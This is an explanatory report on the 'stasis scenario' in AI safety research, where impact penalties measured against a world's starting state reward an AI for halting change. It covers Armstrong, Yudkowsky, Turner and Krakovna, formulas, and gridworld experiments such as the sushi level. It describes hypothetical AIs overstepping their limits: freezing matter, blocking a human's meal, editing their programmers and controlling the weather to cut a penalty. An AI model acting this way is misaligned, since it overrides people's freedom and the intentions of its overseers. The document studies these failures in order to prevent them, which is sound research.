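# The stasis scenario: an AI that halts the world because its objective penalises change

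## What the stasis scenario is and where the idea came from

The stasis scenario is a hypothetical outcome in which an artificial intelligence (AI) halts processes across the world because its objective scores highest when little changes. The idea comes from AI safety research, where several people tried during the 2010s to design "low-impact" systems that would carry out a task and otherwise leave the world alone. The scenario is one way such a design could fail. It involves an AI with far more power over the physical world than any system has today.

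Suppose engineers ask an AI to paint a car pink and, to prevent anything drastic, tell it to change as little else as possible. They expect it to buy some paint, finish the job and stop. Suppose also that the AI measures change by comparing the world at each moment with the world when they switched it on. After the car is painted, traffic still moves, leaves fall, and people are born and die. Each of these events lowers the AI's score, whatever caused it. A sufficiently powerful AI could therefore raise its score by stopping these events and holding the world still.

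Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written on AI risk since the early 2000s, gave the extreme version in *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment. He wrote that a naive measure of impact might have its minimum in "a weird, undesirable place", and gave the example "Freezing all matter into the universe into stasis" without elaborating.

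### Objectives, optimisers and extreme solutions

An objective is the rule by which an AI ranks outcomes, usually by giving each one a number. An optimiser is a system that searches its available actions for the one that leads to the highest number. Only that number guides the search, whatever the designers intended. If the rule differs from what they wanted, the objective is misspecified, and a system that meets it well can produce a result that none of them would have chosen. An impact penalty is a term in the objective that subtracts value in proportion to how far the world departs from a reference state, called the baseline.

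Yudkowsky classed the frozen universe as a case of edge instantiation. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* defines this as a hypothesised problem with advanced AI, in which the best-scoring solution to most objectives that people might write down lies at an extreme edge of what is possible and no longer resembles what they meant. The standard example comes from Bill Hibbard's suggestion that AIs be given the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI with that goal would fill space with microscopic smiley faces, because the smaller each face is, the more of them fit. The ambiguity of the word "smile" is only part of the problem. An AI that picked at random among all the things that might count as smiles would sometimes pick a normal one, but an AI that searches for the maximum always picks an extreme one.

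Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes the mechanism in general terms in a passage that the research group AI Impacts reproduces. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the solution may be very bad for them.

An impact penalty can also lead to an extreme outcome, even though it favours less of something, because the least possible change is itself an extreme. The designers imagine an ordinary quiet world in which the task is done and people go about their business. A measure that simply counts change ranks a world with less traffic above that one, a world with empty roads higher still, and a world without wind or breathing above them all. A frozen universe has the least change, so the AI ranks it highest. Unlike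 in Russell's case, adding more variables to the objective does not fix this problem. The smile objective goes wrong because it leaves things out, but a measure that tracked every particle in existence could still have its optimum in a freeze, because it would count the motions that make up a human life as deviation.

The forum essay *AGI is likely to be cautious* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-level abilities or better) disputes Russell's claim that strong optimisers end up at extremes. It argues that extreme values are likely only when the system knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. A drastic plan can backfire, so a system unsure of its own model does have reason to avoid such plans. But uncertainty can also give a system reason to take drastic action. In another of Arbital's examples, an AI has to fill a cauldron and gets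 full marks once the cauldron is full. It keeps building helpers and pouring in water anyway, because doing so raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Similarly, an AI that wanted a still world and did not know what the weather or its human neighbours would do next could reduce its uncertainty by controlling both.

### Why designers wanted low-impact AI

Researchers proposed penalising change in general because nobody can list every harm in advance. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) begins with innocent goals that a very powerful AI might achieve in harmful ways. It could filter a person's spam by shutting down the whole internet, or get rid of a patient's cancer by killing her and every cell in her body. The usual remedy is to add conditions, such as not killing anyone or inadvertently causing deaths. As the AI's power grows, the conditions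 have to expand to cover imprisonment, then loss of happiness, then loss of liberty, and so on without any obvious end. Armstrong and Levinstein, philosophers then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed instead to make the AI have little effect of any kind. If this were possible, many otherwise dangerous goals would become safe, because the AI would make a few more paperclips or kill a few cancer cells and take no other disruptive action.

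Yudkowsky, in *Safe impact measure* (2015), explained why this might be easier than teaching an AI what people value. "Impact on everything that humans care about" is a complicated quantity that depends on human values. "Impact on everything" is simpler, and it can never be smaller than the first, so a cap on it would also cap the harm. He suggested that aliens with quite different minds, working on the same problem, might well arrive at a measure that humans would also consider safe. He also set a demanding standard: even if the AI suddenly gained perfect control over every particle in the universe, it should have no way to exert a large influence that the measure scored as small. A measure that is lowest when nothing moves fails this standard badly, because such an AI could stop every particle.

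Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, intended impact measures for systems that carry out short-term goals set by their users, rather than ones that pursue open-ended plans of their own. *Four Ways An Impact Measure Could Help Alignment* (2019) lists possible benefits of an impact measure, including limits on early systems of this kind, extra protection while people test an AI that might be dangerous, and a safeguard against extreme solutions when designers may have made mistakes in writing down human values. Arbital likewise counts low impact among the few ways to avoid edge instantiation. The frozen universe is awkward for this last use because the safeguard itself produces the extreme solution.

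### How the idea developed

Stuart Armstrong opened the discussion on the forum LessWrong with *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012). He asked for help expressing mathematically the intuition that if an AI has little impact, a world in which it never existed should not look very different from the one in which it does. His example was an AI that gets credit for up to a thousand paperclips and loses more credit the more its activity shifts the probabilities of future worlds. Reduced impact appealed to him because it would allow time to correct errors and improve security, and perhaps to build something better.

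A precursor to the stasis scenario appeared in the comments below that post. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out "butterfly effects", the large consequences that tiny disturbances can have in chaotic systems such as the weather. In his example, someone asks a confined question-answering AI whether a certain computer program will ever halt, and the AI answers yes. Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze, through a long causal chain, prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI works this out, breaks free and destroys Florida itself, in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

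Paul Christiano, another early researcher in the field, thought the objection failed. A single sneeze is one of an astronomical number of influences on a hurricane, most of them random, so it doesn't change the AI's estimate of the probability of a hurricane. If the penalty depends on the AI's estimates, there is nothing to cancel. Another commenter then replaced the sneeze with a chain of events that an AI could foresee, in which the answer proves a theorem, the theorem leads to new physics, and the physics leads to a new source of energy. Yudkowsky said he would have chosen much the same example. The exchange ended without agreement, though Christiano was more doubtful than Armstrong that a useful low-impact AI was possible.

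Armstrong continued with posts in February and November 2013 and April 2015. His paper with Levinstein is dated 2015 and appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2017. Yudkowsky's page on safe impact measures dates from December 2015 at the latest, and *Low impact*, with its sentence about freezing all matter, from 2016. Also in 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which brought the side effects of AI systems to a wider audience in machine learning. They noted in passing that an agent penalised for any distance from its starting state would resist natural changes too. By August 2019 there was enough new work that Barnett (2019) covered it in its own essay, *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, separate from his survey of the early proposals. Work in the area has continued, and LessWrong's index page on *impact regularization*, another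 name for the use of impact penalties, lists posts as late as December 2025.

Very little of this writing covers the full scenario. Yudkowsky gives it one sentence, as an example of a badly placed minimum. He does not say which measure he means, how an AI would carry out the freeze, whether it could last or how bad it would be. No published work appears to treat those questions together, so an answer has to draw on related research and on inference from the definitions.

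### An idle AI and a frozen world

The stasis scenario is different from a failure in which the AI itself does nothing, though the two are easily confused. Armstrong worried mostly about the AI doing nothing. In his *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), an AI inside a sealed box has to build a paperclip, and it can sit idle, build a paperclip or two and little else, or take over the universe to make sure of its paperclip. He concluded that the main way the design could fail was that the AI would sit idle, and that this would be more likely if the AI turned out to be smarter than its designers had expected. Armstrong and Levinstein also found that the AI does nothing if the penalty is weighted very heavily against the task. The designers could lower the weight gradually until the AI acts, but they might take a million steps through the range in which it does nothing and then, on the next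 step, jump past useful work into dangerous behaviour.

The AI in a stasis scenario is very active, intervening everywhere to stop everything else from doing anything, whereas an idle AI wastes its builders' money. A commenter on Armstrong's 2013 post came close to this distinction when he described a bias towards the status quo "without actual status quo enforcement". He thought such a bias might be a fair approximation to safety in AIs of limited power.

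A penalty encourages different failures depending on whether the AI is penalised for doing nothing. In 2012 Christiano argued from the assumption that an AI can always do nothing without penalty. If the most it can score on its task is 1, it will then never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1, because doing nothing would score better. This argument is sound when the penalty counts only the difference the AI makes, but it fails when the penalty counts all change, whatever its source, as in the case of the pink car, because the penalty then keeps growing while the AI does nothing. Such a penalty creates an interference incentive, which is a reason to stop events that the AI did not cause and that its task does not require it to stop.

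### Three grades of stasis

"Holding the world still" can mean several things, with very different effects on people. The literature has no settled names for them, so the division and labels below are this report's own.

In a *physical freeze*, the AI keeps matter as close to motionless as possible. Yudkowsky's sentence describes this case, which nobody would survive because the freeze would stop the processes that keep a body alive. In a *suspension*, the AI stops living things and their activities but preserves them so that they could in principle resume. In *halted development*, people go on living, working and raising children, but the AI keeps technology, institutions or values from changing.

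Which of these scores best depends largely on what the penalty measures. A measure based on the positions of atoms would tend to favour a physical freeze. One that rewarded keeping organisms both intact and still would favour suspension. A coarser measure might allow a good deal of life to continue. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested tracking millions or billions of different quantities, including the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They meant the AI to keep these close to what they would have been without it. If a designer told the AI to hold them at today's values instead, it might let an economy run as long as the index closed at the same figure every evening, which would be a form of halted development. It might also eliminate the economy. Armstrong and Levinstein say that the closing numbers could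 be defined as the signal on a particular wire, which an AI can keep constant without any traders.

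## Why penalising distance from the starting state rewards a freeze

The AI in the car-painting example lost points for every change in the world, including changes it had nothing to do with. A formula from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, helps to locate the problem. The researchers, who worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind, gave an agent the following reward at each time step:

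r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, and r is the reward for its task. The action leads to a new state, sₜ₊₁, and the deviation measure d gives a number for how far this state is from the baseline, s′ₜ₊₁. The designer chooses β, the positive number of points of task reward that the agent loses for each unit of deviation. The agent looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total of reward minus penalty over time, where each step counts for slightly less than the one before. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use the same form with slightly different symbols and say that it covers most proposals in the literature.

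β is meant to separate side effects from effects that the task requires. In Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a robot crossing a room can save a little time by breaking a vase in its path, and a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Both actions are irreversible. With a suitable β, the penalty exceeds the small gain from the shortcut but not the large reward for the omelette. A strict rule against irreversible actions would forbid making the omelette too.

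### The starting state as a baseline

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the designers switched the agent on, so s′ₜ equals s₀ at every step. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) points out that this baseline requires no computation, whereas others require the agent to simulate what would have happened otherwise. The starting state also seems to contain information about what people want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) observes that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives there. If all the vases are intact, someone has probably been taking care not to break them.

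But people also want many things to change, and the starting state doesn't show which ones. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) notes that using the starting state as the baseline can penalise even the movement of a clock's hands. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already called this approach very naive and warned, without experimental evidence, that the agent "will resist any other source of change", including the actions of other agents.

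Shah and colleagues later saw this happen in a simulation. A robot had to reach a purple door in a room where a toy train moved along a track, and the train would break if the robot stepped on it. One of the robots they tested lost points for any difference between the room's current features and its original ones. The features included each possible location of the train and whether it was broken. This robot immediately broke the train, which kept its location the same. The encoding may explain this, because a train that moves one square changes two location features, those for the square it left and the square it entered, while a wreck on the original square changes only the breakage feature.

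The same penalty worked as intended in another room, where nothing moved except the robot, and the robot walked around a vase. Unlike in the first room, nothing there would have changed without the robot.

### Why a heavier penalty does not help

Suppose a world has 1,000 features, and at every step each has a 1% chance of leaving its starting value for good. The deviation penalty is one point per step for each feature that differs from its starting value. If the AI leaves the world alone, the expected number of changed features after t steps is 1,000 × (1 − 0.99ᵗ), which is 10 after the first step, about 395 after 50 and about 634 after 100. The expected total penalty over 100 steps is about 37,200 points.

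Now suppose the AI can freeze the world at the outset, but doing so changes 50 features. Those 50 stay changed for all 100 steps and nothing else changes, for a total of 5,000 feature-steps. If the AI completes its task either way and earns R points, it scores R − 37,200β by leaving the world alone and R − 5,000β by freezing it. Freezing therefore scores 32,200β more, which is positive for every positive β. Doubling β doubles this margin, so a designer who sees the AI interfering and responds with a heavier penalty strengthens its incentive to freeze the world.

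The AI faces a trade-off only if freezing the world interferes with its task. Suppose the task is worth 50 points and the AI can't do it in a frozen world. It will then prefer to freeze the world if 32,200β is more than 50, which means β above about 0.00155. The designer could prevent the freeze by keeping β below that level, but the penalty would then be too weak to prevent much of the damage it was meant to prevent. A vase broken at the first step would add less than 0.16 points to the penalty over the whole run, so an AI that could gain half a point by breaking it would do so.

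An AI that plans further ahead will also accept a more destructive freeze. Over 100 steps, freezing reduces the total penalty if it disturbs fewer than about 372 of the 1,000 features. Over 1,000 steps, leaving the world alone incurs a penalty of about 901,000 feature-steps, so even a freeze that disturbs 900 features has a lower penalty.

These results depend on changes accumulating. Suppose instead that a feature that has left its starting value has a 50% chance of returning at each step, as a door might open and close. Only about 20 features are then away from their starting values at any time, and leaving the world alone for 100 steps incurs a penalty of about 1,940 feature-steps. A freeze that disturbs 50 features now incurs a larger penalty. An AI in a world that fluctuated around a fixed condition would have little reason to freeze it. The real world has some processes of this kind,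 such as tides, but people also age, buildings wear out and knowledge accumulates. The example also assumes that the AI can freeze the world and that the only penalty for doing so comes from the 50 disturbed features.

### Three measures of what an agent can still do

Counting changed features is a crude way to measure deviation, and the count depends on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues remark that the choice of description and distance measure could determine whether a spinning fan is a constant environment or a constantly changing one. If a feature records the angle of the blades, the fan never stops changing. If the feature records only whether the fan is on, nothing changes until someone switches the fan off.

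Krakovna and colleagues tested three measures based on what the agent can still bring about from the current state, rather than on counting features. The first two use reachability. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the best route and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.99, reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y, about 0.90 if getting there takes ten steps, and 0 if the agent cannot reach y.

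*Unreachability* is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ). With the starting-state baseline, this measures how hard it would be to put everything back as it was at the start. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking another 99. In a test called Box, the agent had to push a box out of its way. It could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side. The agent couldn't restore the exact starting state in either case, because after pushing the box back from the side, the agent would be on the wrong side of the box. Both options therefore received the full penalty, so the agent took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner.

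*Relative reachability* measures how much harder it has become to reach each state in the world. For each state s, it takes R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), replaces any negative result with zero, and averages over all states. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it incurs a larger penalty. With this measure, the agent in Box pushed the box to the side.

Turner and colleagues introduced *attainable utility*, which uses goals in place of states. The designer supplies a set of reward functions, each standing for something the agent might be asked to do. For each function, Vᵣ(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s. The measure is the average of |Vᵣ(s′ₜ) − Vᵣ(sₜ)| over the set, so it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues argued that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably preserve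 its ability to pursue the right one. In their tests, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to produce the cautious behaviour they wanted.

None of these measures penalises motion itself, but if the baseline is the starting state, relative reachability and attainable utility both penalise the loss of any option that existed at the start, whoever or whatever caused it. Fires burn fuel, people eat food and machines wear out, and each closes off something the agent could once have done. The agent can keep its penalty low by preventing these events. The resulting stasis would be closer to suspension, or to a world in which the AI rations every irreversible act, than to a physical freeze, because the agent needs intact, usable objects to keep its options open.

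### The sushi experiment

Krakovna and colleagues tested for this behaviour in a gridworld, a simulation in which an agent moves between the squares of a small grid. This one represents a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. After each of the agent's actions, the belt carries a dish one square to the right, and a human eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. The designers wanted it to leave the dish alone.

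The agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. The researchers judged it with a separate performance score hidden from the agent, an idea they took from an earlier set of test levels, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). They scaled the score so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant taking the human's food off the belt. For each penalty, they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best.

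With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8. It had no reason to prefer either route and left the dish alone most of the time. With the starting-state baseline, it scored 0 under both relative reachability and attainable utility. When the human eats the dish, every state that contains the dish goes out of reach, and this baseline counts the loss against the agent. Tuning β did not help, for the same reason as in the example with 1,000 features. Both routes earned the same 50 points in the same number of steps, so even a small penalty led the agent to take the dish. With baselines that describe what would have happened without the agent, it performed nearly perfectly under the same measures.

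Unreachability was an exception, because it did not produce interference even with the starting-state baseline. The agent in this level can never return to the starting state, so unreachability stayed at its maximum of 1 whether or not the agent saved the dish. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary on DeepMind's safety research blog, describes the penalty as equivalent to penalising each move and says that it avoids interference "arguably, for the wrong reason". If the agent could return to the start by stopping some process, unreachability would give it a reason to do so.

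Turner and colleagues independently obtained a similar result. In their level, a pallet moves towards a human, and the agent can block it while heading for its goal. They compared seven agents, including one with no penalty and several versions of their own design, each with one feature altered. Only the version with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet. The agreement is useful because the two groups wrote separate code and used different settings. However, their levels were much alike, and they were testing predictions that researchers had already discussed.

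*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility and replaces the fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts as the system runs, to guarantee a limit on how often violations occur. This could help if the weight is badly chosen. It would not remove the incentive in the sushi level, which comes from the baseline and is present at any weight above zero.

### A formal definition of interference

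The sushi experiment shows interference in one case. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines in general when an objective encourages it. The paper replaces the penalty with a bonus, called an auxiliary reward, for being able to carry out an unknown later task in the same world. Each possible task is to reach a particular state. F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is the value of attempting it from state s, which is 1 if the agent is already at the goal and shrinks by a factor of γ for every step it needs. Until the episode ends, the bonus in state s is β(1 − γ) times the sum of F(i)Vᵢ(s) over all the tasks. If the only possible later task is to return to the starting state, the bonus becomes a reward for reversibility, which is the unreachability penalty restated as a reward.

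To test for interference, the designer picks a default policy, such as doing nothing, and sets the task reward to zero, so that the agent receives only the bonus. If some other policy then has a higher expected total from the starting state than the default, there is an interference incentive. The reasoning is that an agent should depart from the default only for the sake of its task, so without a task it should have no reason to depart. The same test works for a penalty. In the world of 1,000 features, with the task removed, doing nothing scores −37,200β and freezing scores −5,000β, so there is an interference incentive.

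Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the definition with a world that starts in state x₀ and has one other state, x₁. Action *a* moves the world irreversibly to x₁, and action *b* keeps it in x₀. The default policy is always to choose *a*, so the world changes unless the agent chooses *b*. The later task will be to reach either x₀ (with probability F₀) or x₁ (with probability F₁).

From x₀ the agent could do either task. If the task is to reach x₀, it is already there and gets a value of 1. If the task is to reach x₁, it needs one step and gets γ. The expected value of being in x₀ is therefore F₀ + γF₁. From x₁ it can do only the second task, so the expected value is F₁. An agent that stays in x₀ forever collects the first amount at every step, and the total, after discounting, is

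β(F₀ + γF₁).

An agent that follows the default spends one step in x₀ and the rest in x₁, and collects

(1 − γ)β(F₀ + γF₁) + γβF₁.

Subtracting the second total from the first gives γβ(F₀ + γF₁ − F₁). Staying put is therefore the better choice whenever F₀ is greater than (1 − γ)F₁.

This condition is easy to meet. If γ is 0.99 and the two tasks are equally likely, the agent earns 0.995β by staying put and about 0.505β under the default. The default does better only if the later task is more than 100 times as likely to require x₁ as x₀. The size of β again makes no difference, and the condition becomes even easier to meet as γ approaches 1, meaning the agent is more patient. The agent prefers x₀ because it can get from there to x₁ but not back. Such an agent counts any one-way change as a loss, even one that people would welcome, such as a child growing up.

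The researchers then compared several auxiliary rewards in gridworlds. In a new version of the sushi level, the agent had to take a longer route to interfere with the dish. Three other kinds of level tested for ordinary side effects: a vase on the shortest path, the box from the earlier study, and puzzles based on the game Sokoban. In the Sokoban puzzles, the agent collected two or three coins and could reach them faster by pushing boxes into positions where it could not retrieve the boxes. For each reward, the researchers used the highest β that still let the agent do its task. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

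| Auxiliary reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks with default, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with default, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

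The plain future-task reward eliminated side effects in every level where the researchers could compute it exactly, but it also made the agent take the human's food in every episode. Both results occurred because the agent was trying to keep later tasks possible. In the rows marked "with default", the agent got credit only for later tasks that would still have been possible under the default policy, which removed the interference.

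A separate calculation confirmed that the agents with exact rewards had learned the best possible policy for their objective, so more training would not have stopped them from interfering. The agents that estimated the reward with a small neural network interfered less often, in 0.64 cases per episode. But they also used a lower discount factor, 0.95 instead of 0.99, so the comparison doesn't show whether weaker optimisers are less prone to the problem.

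### Clingy agents

Alexander Turner had described the same problem in June 2018 in *Worrying about the Vase*, a forum post published under the name TurnTrout. He called an agent "clingy" if it avoids certain effects itself and also stops other people from causing them. His example was whitelisting, a method he had designed. The agent has a list of permitted changes, such as one kind of object turning into another, and loses points for every other change it observes in the objects around it. In 100 randomly generated gridworlds with moderate sensor noise, this agent caused no side effects, while an ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. These tests measured the damage an agent did on its way to a goal, not how it would respond to changes it hadn't caused. Turner concluded from the design itself that the whitelisting agent was clingy.

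In a short passage headed "Stasis", Turner also described what a powerful clingy agent might do. Such an agent should not want to take people apart for their atoms, since that change would not be on the whitelist. But if the penalty were large compared with the reward for its task, the easiest way to prevent forbidden changes might be to put "any relevant objects in some kind of protected stasis" and then pursue the task around them. This is closer to suspension than to Yudkowsky's frozen matter, because the whitelisting agent is penalised when an object becomes a different kind of thing, not when its particles move. Turner thought this outcome might be avoidable if the task objective were at least almost right and the penalty were weighted properly.

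One way to avoid clinginess is to penalise an agent only for the changes it causes, but Turner doubted that these can be clearly separated from other changes. He imagined a series of ways someone might be involved in a small forest fire in California, from lighting it, to persuading another person to light it, to setting off a long chain of events that ends with a stranger striking a match. In every case the fire happens if the person acts and not otherwise. He suggested that people regard the remote cases as beyond their control largely because they can't foresee them. An AI with much better foresight would have fewer such cases, and he called the problem "a gaping hole in the heart of impact measures". It affects any baseline designed to isolate the agent's own effects. The starting-state baseline isn't designed to isolate them, so it produces clinginess in its simplest form.

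### What gridworlds cannot show about a powerful AI

The direction of the incentive is the part of these results most likely to carry over to a more capable system. Lindner and colleagues limit their review to side effects that would still occur if an agent had access to an oracle that found the best policy for its reward. Interference under a starting-state baseline is one of these side effects. It follows from the objective, so greater intelligence would not remove it. A more capable agent would have more ways to hold things still and would be better at finding them.

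The experiments provide much less evidence about how far such an agent would go. In the sushi level, the agent can stop the only process outside its control with a single move, and the human doesn't react to losing the meal. The designers included this opportunity to interfere to test whether the agent would take it. A real AI would have to discover how to stop things, and would meet resistance and unintended consequences. Freezing one dish is also no evidence that an agent would try to freeze everything. That depends on how hard each further process is to stop, compared with the penalty avoided by stopping it, and no gridworld has measured this difficulty.

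Krakovna and colleagues chose simple levels because the behaviour would be harder to isolate in complex ones, and they describe their results as a proof of concept. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) notes that each standard gridworld contains a single, immediate side effect. It contrasts them with SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley built from Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules and a small disturbance can spread chaotically. Wainwright and Eckersley worry that relying on small handmade levels will produce "safety by overfitting", meaning agents that are safe only in the situations their designers thought to test.

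SafeLife also makes it harder to tell interference from sensible precaution. Some levels contain a spawner, a cell that keeps producing new life and disrupts whatever the agent is building. Wainwright and Eckersley say the best play in one such level is to fence in the spawner with crates and then complete the task. Under the definition of an interference incentive, this is acceptable if the agent does it to help with its task and objectionable if it does it to reduce a penalty, but an observer would see the same behaviour in both cases.

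The measures may also behave differently outside a gridworld, which has a limited number of states and often lets the agent return to one exactly. Turner observed that because of entropy, the tendency of physical systems towards disorder, it may be impossible to restore the universe to an earlier configuration. In that case unreachability, applied to an exact physical description, would always be at its maximum, as it was in the sushi level, and would give an AI no reason to freeze anything. Relative reachability need not have this problem, because it averages over many states and can still be worse for a course of events that closes off more of them. But Krakovna and colleagues computed it by comparing every pair of states, which they say is not practical for anything more complex than a gridworld. A real system would have to use a simplified description of the world with far fewer states,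 and its designers' choice of categories would then determine which changes the AI had a reason to prevent.

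## Penalising departure from what would have happened without the AI

The standard way to remove the interference incentive is to compare the world with how it would have been if the AI had done nothing from the start, rather than with its starting state. Researchers call this hypothetical world the inaction baseline. Leaves fall and people grow old in both worlds, so the AI no longer loses points for these changes or gains any by preventing them.

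### Comparing worlds with the AI on and off

Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI the objective

U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ is the weight of the penalty, like β in the earlier formula. They want u to have an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without great difficulty. Without a limit, the AI could accept any amount of impact in exchange for a large enough gain on its task.

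R depends on how the world with the AI on differs from the world with it off. To make the second world a real possibility, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the starting signal travels along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The designers can make X almost certain without spoiling the comparison, because the probability of an outcome given ¬X does not depend on how likely ¬X is. However, people who saw the AI fail to start would probably try again, which complicates the comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running. Any difference between the two worlds then comes from the AI's decisions, not from people knowing that it exists.

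Exact arrangements of particles are no use here, because an arrangement that includes a running AI cannot occur in the world where the AI is off. The designers therefore describe each world by a long list of coarser variables, such as air pressures and share prices, and treat two worlds with the same list as the same. If V_w is the list for world w, one of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposed penalties is

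R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The AI estimates how probable each possible list of values is with the AI on and with it off. The penalty is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any list.

In a world described by ten yes-or-no variables, this formula gives a heavy penalty for freezing all ten but hardly any for freezing five. Suppose each variable is equally likely to come out either way at some future date. With the AI off, each of the 1,024 possible lists of values then has a probability of 1/1,024. An AI that fixes all ten variables makes one list certain, so R is 1,023/1,024, almost the maximum of 1. An AI that fixes only five leaves 32 equally likely lists, so R is 1/32 − 1/1,024, or about 0.03. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could also work. If R were half the sum of all the differences, fixing five variables would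 give about 0.97.

The inaction baseline also reverses the result in the world of 1,000 drifting features. Suppose the same random changes occur whether or not the AI is on. An AI that leaves the world alone then matches the baseline and incurs no penalty. If it freezes the world, the 50 features it disturbs differ from the baseline at all 100 steps, for a total of 5,000 feature-steps. The other 950 stay at their starting values but drift in the baseline, which adds about 35,400 feature-steps. Freezing now scores about 40,400β less than doing nothing, so a heavier penalty makes the AI less inclined to freeze the world.

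Krakovna and colleagues proved a more general result for their future-task reward, the bonus for being able to carry out an unknown later task. In the version with a default policy, a simulated reference agent follows the default, and the real agent's credit for a later task is γ^max(n, n′), where n and n′ are the numbers of steps the real and reference agents would need to complete it. If the real agent also follows the default, n equals n′ and the credit is γ^n′. Reducing n below n′ earns nothing extra, because the larger number is still n′, and raising n above n′ loses credit. No policy can therefore earn more from the bonus than the default does, so the bonus creates no interference incentive. The proof applies only to deterministic worlds, in which the same actions always have the same results.

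### Keeping the world on its expected course

An AI has to act to complete a task, and its actions have consequences that would not have occurred without it. It can lower its penalty by cancelling those consequences. Yudkowsky called the resulting pressures to control the world "stasis incentives". He imagined an AI that has to cure cancer with the least possible impact, where impact is the distance between the actual outcome and the outcome if the AI had done nothing.

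In one of his cases, the AI edits its programmers so that they act as they would have if it had received the task and done nothing. Programmers who have just seen a cure for cancer behave differently from programmers looking at an unresponsive machine, and each difference adds to the penalty. In another case, the AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its expected state. Even a thumb twitch has a tiny gravitational effect on distant atoms, so an AI that counts every such effect always has more to correct.

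Despite the scenario's name, the world keeps changing in both of these cases. Children grow up and companies fail in the world without the AI, so an AI that halted these processes would depart further from the baseline every day. It has a reason to make sure that they happen on schedule, and if something it did leads people to live differently, to push them back towards the lives they would have led without it. People could lose most of their freedom as a result.

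Yudkowsky's remaining case is closer to a freeze. The AI's first action disturbs the weather, and it then builds a weather-control system to keep its later actions from doing the same. This changes how the AI's surroundings respond to it, whereas in the other two cases the AI corrects particular events. An AI that expects to act many times has a general reason to make the world less sensitive to its actions, and one way to do this is to reduce the activity in it. A motionless atmosphere, for example, cannot turn a small disturbance into a storm. Yudkowsky did not take the example this far, and an AI could control the atmosphere without making it motionless.

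The inaction baseline can also fail when there is more than one AI. Armstrong noticed that if two AIs have the same task and each would take over if the other did nothing, both can conclude that they have almost no impact, because each compares the world with one in which the other does the work. If each would freeze the world in the other's absence, then each has a frozen world as its baseline and incurs no penalty for freezing it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making such AIs indifferent to one another, but they call this a patch for a particular problem and do not claim that it prevents others.

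### Chaos and the return of the freeze

So far the example with 1,000 features has assumed that the same random changes happen in both worlds. But many real processes are chaotic, so anything the AI does can change how they turn out. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the morning of a very close election. He votes for Alice, partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and his vote decides the election. They argue that this should count as low impact, since any number of trivial events could have decided such an election. But a penalty that compared the actual world with the particular world in which the AI stayed off would count everything that followed from Alice's victory.

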